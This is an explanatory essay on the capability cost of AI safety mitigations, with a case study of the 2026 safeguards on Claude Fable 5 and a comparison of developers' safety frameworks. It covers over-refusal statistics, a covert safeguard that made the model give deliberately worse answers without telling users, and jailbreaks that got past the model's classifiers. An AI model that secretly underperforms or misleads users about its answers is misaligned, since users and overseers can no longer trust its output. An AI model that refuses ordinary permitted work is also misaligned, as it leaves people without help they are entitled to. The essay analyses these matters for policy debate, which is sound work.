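# When safety mitigations cost capability, who decides the acceptable trade

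## What safety mitigations cost, and who pays

A safety mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance that an AI system causes harm. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. The same skills can help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus, so developers add measures against such uses. Most of these measures also disadvantage people who mean no harm. For example, a nurse who asks about a toxin may get a refusal, or a laboratory may wait months for access to a model that already exists.

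This loss is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The *Alignment Tax* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk, includes developers' extra time, extra computing and lower performance as well as money. The idea goes back to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *Aligning adds time* (2017) that a careful project to build advanced AI would take longer than a reckless one by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less. The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea.

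### The main kinds of mitigation

Safety training changes the model itself. After a model has learned from its text, the developer trains it further on harmful requests paired with the refusals it should give. The model loses some skill and refuses more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on a small open model. One existing training method raised the model's safety score on two sets of harmful prompts from 52 to 94 out of 100. Its average score on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 61.5, and its refusals of harmless test questions rose from under 5% to 35%.

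People wouldn't see that 35% in daily use, because the test questions all look suspicious on the surface. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a better guide to ordinary use. It found that three models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, though some of those refusals may have been justified.

A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system that checks a model's requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it judges risky, without changing the model itself. It uses extra computing power and wrongly blocks some harmless requests. According to *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version Anthropic built for its Claude models increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Its 2026 successor adds about 1% to computing and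 refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

Users often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the classifier or the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the two separately for Claude Opus 5 on a hard over-refusal test. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model declined another 6.2%. The distinction matters for reducing these refusals because a developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model.

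Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it. This suits models that anyone can download, because a downloaded model runs without its developer's classifiers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

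The cost of filtering lands on neighbouring knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports an experiment in removing biology from a language model's training text, with the loss expressed as a compute penalty against a model that learned from everything. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science the penalty was 7% for weak filtering and 67% for strict filtering. On history, culture and geography there was no penalty at all; the filtered models did slightly better, having read more about those subjects in place of the missing biology. (The measure is how well the model predicts text, which is only a stand-in for what it can do.)

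Access limits keep the full model from everyone except selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software. Users admitted under such a scheme lose some privacy, because the developer has to learn who they are and what they work on in order to vet them. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to models at this level of capability for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks and wrongful blocks. It says that it does not train models on this data, but customers whose requests never trigger a safeguard lose as much confidentiality as those whose requests do.

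Delaying a release is the bluntest of these measures, since it makes every user wait. It is also the one that developers most often trade against the others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with nearly all biology questions blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by "weeks or months". Other users got the model sooner, but it was much less useful to biologists.

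### Two errors and one threshold

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks and flags those that reach a set threshold. At the current threshold, it catches 99 of the harmful requests and misses one, which is a false negative. It also flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, which gives about 500,000 false positives. The developer may use a fallback, which sends flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. A student whose question about how vaccines work is wrongly flagged then still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

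So the classifier stops roughly 5,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. This is because harmful requests are rare, not because the classifier is bad. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that watch AI models for misbehaviour, uses the two standard error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that get through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Neither depends on how common harm is, so they conceal the imbalance. More than 99% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, but only about one in 5,000 is correct on the chatbot's real traffic. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, warn against judging a monitor by scores that depend on the mix of cases, because test sets contain a far higher share of misuse than any deployed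 system encounters.

By moving the refusal threshold, a developer can reduce either the harmful requests the system answers or the harmless ones it refuses, but doing so increases the other error. How good this trade is depends on how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless requests are. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two numbers from signal detection theory. The first, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and the second, c, gives the position of the threshold. If the system refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share F of harmless ones, then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

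For the invented classifier H is 99% and F is 0.5%, so d′ is about 4.9. Suppose that the scores of both groups do follow bell curves of equal width. Sliding the threshold in steps of half a standard deviation then gives these monthly averages:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step stricter | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1,900,000 |
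| As in the example | 99.0 | 1.0 | 500,000 |
| One step looser | 96.6 | 3.4 | 105,000 |
| Two steps looser | 90.8 | 9.2 | 17,000 |

Catching each additional harmful request means blocking more harmless ones than the last catch did. Going from two steps looser to one step looser blocks about 15,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught. The next step blocks about 165,000 per catch, and the last about 1.8 million. The average of 5,000 doesn't show this increase, but a developer deciding whether to tighten has to weigh the harmless requests blocked for the next catch. Real scores don't follow two bell curves this neatly, not least because attackers disguise their requests and keep changing the disguise.

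A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. If new training data moved the two curves half a standard deviation further apart, the developer could still catch 99 harmful requests while blocking only 105,000 harmless ones. Loosening the threshold by one step would also reduce the number of harmless requests blocked to that level, but it would let through between two and three more harmful requests a month.

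In practice, the threshold is often set by first fixing a limit on false positives. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in their experiments so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat prompts, then measured how well it withstood attacks. Pramod and colleagues likewise fix a limit on false positives and look for the monitor that catches the most within it. This order is practical because developers have plenty of harmless traffic to measure against and hardly any harmful traffic. But someone has to choose the limit, whether 0.1%, 1% or 5%, because the measurements don't determine it.

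### Who bears which error

The developer chooses the trade-off, but mostly other people live with the result. The harmless users who are wrongly refused are mainly those whose normal work looks dangerous, such as virologists, toxicologists and people who test computer networks for weaknesses. A person who wants help with a cover letter may never be refused. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts, which ranged from benign to potentially dangerous. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%, so a biologist's access depends heavily on the choice of supplier. Weidener and colleagues also point out that when a model directs a chain of automated research steps, a refusal at any step ends the whole run.

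When a safeguard misses a harmful request, third parties bear any harm that follows. They are the people who would catch a disease or lose their medical records as a result, and most of them have no dealings with the developer. Many misses would come to nothing because the person asking lacks the skill or the will to go on, but a few might do very serious harm.

Both errors also hurt the developer. It pays for the computing, it loses customers who tire of refusals, and a disaster traced to its model could ruin it. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and a pandemic would do far more damage than that. Wrongful blocks also come to light sooner than misses. Blocked users complain the same day, while a miss looks like any other answered request until somebody investigates or the harm occurs. This may usually push developers towards loose thresholds, but Anthropic did the opposite when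 it launched Fable 5 with a broad block on biology. It wrote that it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, and that it accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

Arguments over such choices tend to mix three questions: how much capability a mitigation removes, how much loss is acceptable, and who may decide. Measurement can settle only the first, and even there the choice of measure can easily involve a value judgement. Sun and colleagues rank training methods by the harmonic mean of a safety score and the percentage of harmless questions answered. This ranks a method that refuses 35% of harmless test questions and scores 94 on safety above one that refuses 2% and scores 59. The formula gives safety and helpfulness equal weight. A hospital choosing a model for its doctors might give helpfulness more weight and reverse the ranking without disputing any of the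 measurements.

Knowing how much capability to give up for safety doesn't give anyone the authority to impose that loss. A developer might pick the same threshold a wise regulator would have picked, and a researcher blocked by it could still ask what entitled a private company to make that choice. A legislature may have every right to decide and still set the threshold badly.

The developer, its users and customers, or public authorities could decide how much capability to give up for safety. The developer knows the system best and can change a threshold within days, but it sells the product whose risks it is judging. Users and customers know what they lose when a request is blocked and can switch to another provider, though they have little reason to consider harm to strangers. Public authorities can represent those strangers and impose rules on every developer at once, but they work slowly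 and depend on the developers for much of their information.

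## How one model's safeguards were set and reset: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Over the next twelve weeks, Anthropic made four changes to the safeguards on the model and its successor, Fable 5.1. Angry researchers prompted the first change, and the US government prompted the second. Anthropic chose the timing of the other two, though customers had complained about the blocks.

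### 9 June: a wide margin at launch

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic at first considered too dangerous to release widely. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same model without some of the safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. A simple detector checks the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious requests to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user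 saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback to the older model.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) used a diagram to explain how strictly the company had set these classifiers. The diagram places requests on a strip, from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right. In between are ambiguous requests, such as a request to find security flaws in a program, which could come from a defender or an attacker. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a line across the strip. Anthropic draws this line to the left of the ambiguous requests, among requests that it thinks are probably harmless. The band of harmless requests that this blocks is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

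In July Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to do:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
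| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes within the margin |

Companies pay security testers to attack their networks. This work is harmless, but the testers' requests fall in the second row. Anthropic meant to block these requests, so it doesn't count them as false positives, and its false-positive figures therefore leave out part of what honest users lost.

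Anthropic's safeguards were most restrictive in biology. Earlier Claude models had blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, whereas Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. One reason was an exercise in which six small teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams of specialists. This suggested that the model could stand in for scarce expertise, though six teams are too few to prove much. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and added the broad block because it was still worried.

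At launch Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That average includes the many people who never ask about biology or security. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers, who use more scientific questions and saw more blocking. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

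What a blocked user lost depended on how well Opus 4.8 could do the job. Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, the score was 93.18%, and when every refusal counted as a failure, it was 55.56%. It follows that Opus 4.8 got at least five in six of the refused questions right, so on exam questions the fallback made up most of the loss. Longer work suffered more. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. (The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss.)

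### 10 and 11 June: a safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a restriction on helping people build frontier models, the most capable AI models, and Anthropic had decided not to tell users when this safeguard acted. Fable 5 would still answer questions about, for example, the computing systems used to train large models, but its answers would be deliberately worse. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quoted the original system card passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The safeguard's methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up rivals who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards.

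Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted the system card's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The burden on those organisations could be heavy. If they sent an average amount of traffic, 0.03% of all requests would be around 30% of theirs. AI companies probably send far more than average, so the true share was likely lower, but the affected users had no way to work it out.

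The reaction was fierce, even among people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026) quoted several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Lambert found the visible blocks on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, though he wouldn't accept a model that becomes less intelligent without the user's knowledge.

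Anthropic gave way within two days. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests already did. The company said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that people who can see which requests trigger a safeguard can rephrase them until one gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with very few false positives, and the company can release it sooner.

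This is sensible engineering, but secrecy also misleads honest users. A researcher whose work the system wrongly flags gets a poor answer, may trust it, and has no reason to complain. If the false positive were visible, the researcher would simply get Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, but a hidden one can also lead them to spend weeks acting on bad advice. Since blocked users are normally the ones who report mistakes, only Anthropic could have checked whether there really were very few false positives.

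The reversal left the restriction in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using the model to build rivals, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake.

### 12 June to 1 July: suspension and a stricter classifier

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

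The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested whether this gave an attacker anything new. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

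A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On Anthropic's diagram, the Amazon researchers had crossed the line but were still inside the safety margin, where requests were unlikely to do harm. The margin exists partly so that a small failure of the classifier exposes little. A more serious jailbreak would reach past the margin to one harmful task, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the model returned.

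Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. It reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That judgement is about the safeguards in general and doesn't confirm that the Amazon finding was harmless. But Amazon and the government both had the report, so either could repeat the comparison with weaker models.

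Even so, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't give a figure for the increase. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The stricter classifier seems to have had little benefit. If an attacker can get the same help from Haiku 4.5, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents almost nothing, and programmers face extra interruptions. The draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published soon afterwards applies the same logic, placing any jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools in the lowest band, regardless of other factors. By that standard, the finding that led to Fable 5 being taken offline would rank at or near the bottom. The government may reasonably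 have feared in the first days that the method could give attackers more help than that, but this would justify a temporary suspension, not a lasting increase in false positives.

The suspension limited use of Fable 5 far more than any setting of the classifiers did. Nobody could use the model for 19 days, whereas the launch safeguards had interrupted fewer than one session in twenty.

### 7 August: fewer blocks in biology

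In August, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic first rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then built new training examples from those rules. After the retraining, people could use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or understand their symptoms, and doctors got more help with clinical work.

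Professional biologists gained much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it would give vetted researchers a separate route to access.

The 85% drop applies only to biology fallbacks, so most people would have noticed a smaller change. Total fallbacks would drop by a little over 40% in a chat app where biology made up half of them, and by less than 9% in a coding tool where it made up a tenth.

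### Broad blocking or a later launch

The dates roughly support Anthropic's claim that refining the biology classifier before launch would have taken "weeks or months". The improved classifier arrived 59 days after launch, although the suspension took up almost a third of that time and may have occupied some of the same staff.

The argument is strong as far as users are concerned. A biologist who was blocked in June got Opus 4.8, the same model they would have had if Anthropic had released nothing. Delaying the release would have kept Fable 5 from everyone else without giving biologists anything in the meantime.

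Some critics objected that the safeguards blocked the most valuable work. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would turn away people working on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He argued that limiting such capabilities to a few people slows science. Anthropic says that AI's greatest opportunity is in biology and medicine, so it can hardly call this loss minor. But Neyshabur's complaint is a reason to improve the classifier quickly or give researchers access sooner, and not an argument for a later launch, because a delay wouldn't have helped those researchers.

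A better objection is that the comparison leaves out the people whom misuse would harm. Far more people can try to get past a model's safeguards once it is public. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic released the model while this testing was still going on. The early launch helped programmers who got Fable 5 in June, but it exposed others, such as hospitals with weak computer security, to some extra risk that they had no say in.

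Anthropic also had more than two options. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. If it had done so a month or two earlier, it might have launched on the same day with a narrower block. Anthropic chose the launch date itself, which Goldman points out was just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. But Lambert estimates that Anthropic had already held the model back for at least two months after training it, so it had accepted some delay before turning to the broad block.

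### 1 September: Fable 5.1

With Fable 5.1, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous Fable 5 safeguards, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* presented the reduction as an answer to a major complaint from developers, some of whom wanted to rely less on Claude.

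Part of the fall comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, as Opus 5 already was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which people receive software, because attackers are more likely to work from those. Most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was find vulnerabilities. Less than three months after their results led to the suspension, Anthropic was openly offering the same kind of help to anyone who has the source code.

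The starting point for the 60% cut matters too. If "previous safeguards" means the ones in force since July, some of the improvement undoes that month's tightening. For example, if the July classifier had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut from there would leave them only 40% below the level at launch. The system card does confirm that false positives are lower than at launch.

Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the underlying model had become better at attacking software. In a Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98% of attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1's safeguards therefore still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. This is almost certainly the improvement already announced in August, because the system card states that Fable 5.1 has the same biological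 safeguards as Fable 5.

### How many harmful requests got through

The 85% and 60% figures measure interruptions. To judge whether users gained at other people's expense, one would also need to know what share of harmful requests got past the classifiers before and after each change. Anthropic has published very little about this, and gave no figure for biology.

The closest figure to a miss rate at launch comes from ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to break into part of the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, but nobody was trying to evade them. The "over 99%" figure from July covers only the behaviour in the Amazon report. In August, Anthropic wrote that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

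The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the classifiers flagged every harmful cybersecurity example in the test. That is reassuring about plain requests, but a perfect score can't show whether the classifiers have become worse at catching harder or better disguised ones. The new card also discusses ExploitBench but gives no figure to compare with the 407.

The missing number matters because loosening a threshold lets more harmful requests through, while making a classifier more accurate doesn't have to. If the developer of the invented chatbot classifier cut false positives by 85% only by loosening the threshold, the classifier would miss about four harmful requests in 100 instead of one. Anthropic describes the August update as a gain in accuracy, which is plausible because it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier. But its diagram of the update also shows the line moving towards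 the harmful end, so Anthropic may have both improved the classifier's accuracy and loosened the threshold.

Anthropic has some reason to be careful, since a detailed table of the classifier's misses by topic would show attackers which topics to try. One figure per classifier version, measured on the same private set of harmful biology requests, would reveal very little. Anthropic presumably has such figures already, because it checked the new classifier against harmful content before releasing it.

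## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

Much of the case for letting developers decide is that they know things outsiders don't. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, outsiders could see that it blocked fewer requests, but only Anthropic could see whether more harmful requests were getting through. Developers can also correct a bad threshold within days, and they are accountable for the outcome if they get it wrong.

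### What developers know and how fast they can act

Judging a safeguard requires knowing what the model can do without it and what the model still does with it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers published only one of the two. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they gave four models chemistry questions mild enough to pass the safeguards, then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the mild questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A developer can switch the safeguards off and test what the model can do directly.

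Developers can also attack their own safeguards on a scale that outsiders struggle to match. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways past its classifiers. It aimed to build an automated system that would do at least as well as all the participants together on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. If Anthropic's assessment is right, the system now finds as much as hundreds of outside testers, though Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

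The argument from speed is easier to check. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had been testing an unreleased model called Astra. The results had come in "over the past few days", according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy. No legislature works at that pace. Anthropic has likewise extended its safeguards to cover new ways of breaking widely used encryption, as Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* explains, and it needed nobody's permission. (Cryptographers look for such weaknesses in order to repair them, so some of them presumably lost a useful assistant.)

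A developer can also improve the classifier itself instead of only moving its threshold. A regulator could order a company to block fewer than 1% of harmless biology questions, and the company could comply by letting more harmful ones through. Only the company can write new training data and build a classifier that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. If the same people deal with the consequences of both kinds of mistake, they have a reason to look for that improvement.

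Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that good choices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own hiring. It also works only for practices that recruits, customers or journalists notice, and they would find it hard to notice a low miss rate on private test data.

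Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Developers do sometimes hold back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up.

These arguments make a good case for letting developers run the safeguards, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much capability to give up. Anthropic can use its traffic data to find out how many virologists a threshold blocks, but not to decide how many blocked virologists are as bad as one harmful request that gets through. A company can also share some of its knowledge by letting outside experts see the same results, though its ability to act quickly is harder to hand over.

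In Anthropic's view, developers decide only for now, because nobody else is ready to. Its safety policy states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, and would limit the pace of development.

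### The rules that developers have written for themselves

The three leading American developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that specifies which safeguards a capability requires and who approves a release. These frameworks cover only the most serious risks, such as weapons that could kill thousands of people.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy lists capability thresholds. A model reaches the first when it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic then maintains protections that include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. A model reaches a higher threshold when it could replace the few specialists able to develop new weapons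 of this kind. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 did not reach this threshold. Other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard it recommends for the industry is "a strong argument" that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't.

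Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a role in governing the company. If Anthropic makes a noteworthy change to a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it has to mention the change, usually in a later report. A retrained classifier like August's could fall under this rule, but nobody outside management has to approve it in advance.

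OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) still appears to be in force, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was preparing a new version. The framework distinguishes High from Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. In September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model to get a Critical rating. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

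OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, approves or rejects it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also has two tiers. Tracked Capability Levels mark a risk of significant harm, and Critical Capability Levels mark a risk of severe harm. A model at either level may go on general release once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. At the critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Google doesn't explain who makes up the governance function. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written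 by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for not naming who can block a release or explaining what happens when internal teams disagree.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Tracked or Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
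| **What is enough** | Anthropic's planned protections; "a strong argument" for safety is only a recommendation | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" |
| **Who recommends** | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| **Who signs off** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership | "Appropriate governance function" |
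| **Who can overrule** | Board and Trust, but only where the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Board | Not named |
| **Do benefits or costs count?** | Yes, as benefits to the world | Not in the test itself | Yes, as costs to innovation |

The standards for sufficient safeguards leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify a level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google's "acceptable level" has the same problem. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

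Google is the most open about weighing the downsides of mitigations. It wants them to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and argues that more security against the theft of models with dangerous hacking skills probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's test mentions only risk, although the word "sufficiently" lets its leadership consider other factors.

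But none of the three frameworks limits the share of harmless requests that a developer may refuse, so a company could block every biology question indefinitely and still comply with all of them. Anthropic's policy neither required nor prevented the broad block on biology at Fable 5's launch. The frameworks set a loose minimum for safety and leave developers to decide how much usefulness to give up as part of ordinary product decisions.

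### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

All three companies allow themselves to consider what their rivals release. They assess marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what attackers can already do with others. Anthropic made this argument in June, when weaker models proved able to do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

Google considers rivals' models in every assessment of misuse. It writes that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It doesn't promise to tell anyone when this argument has changed a decision.

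OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described this provision as a sign of competitive pressure. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing its requirements won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

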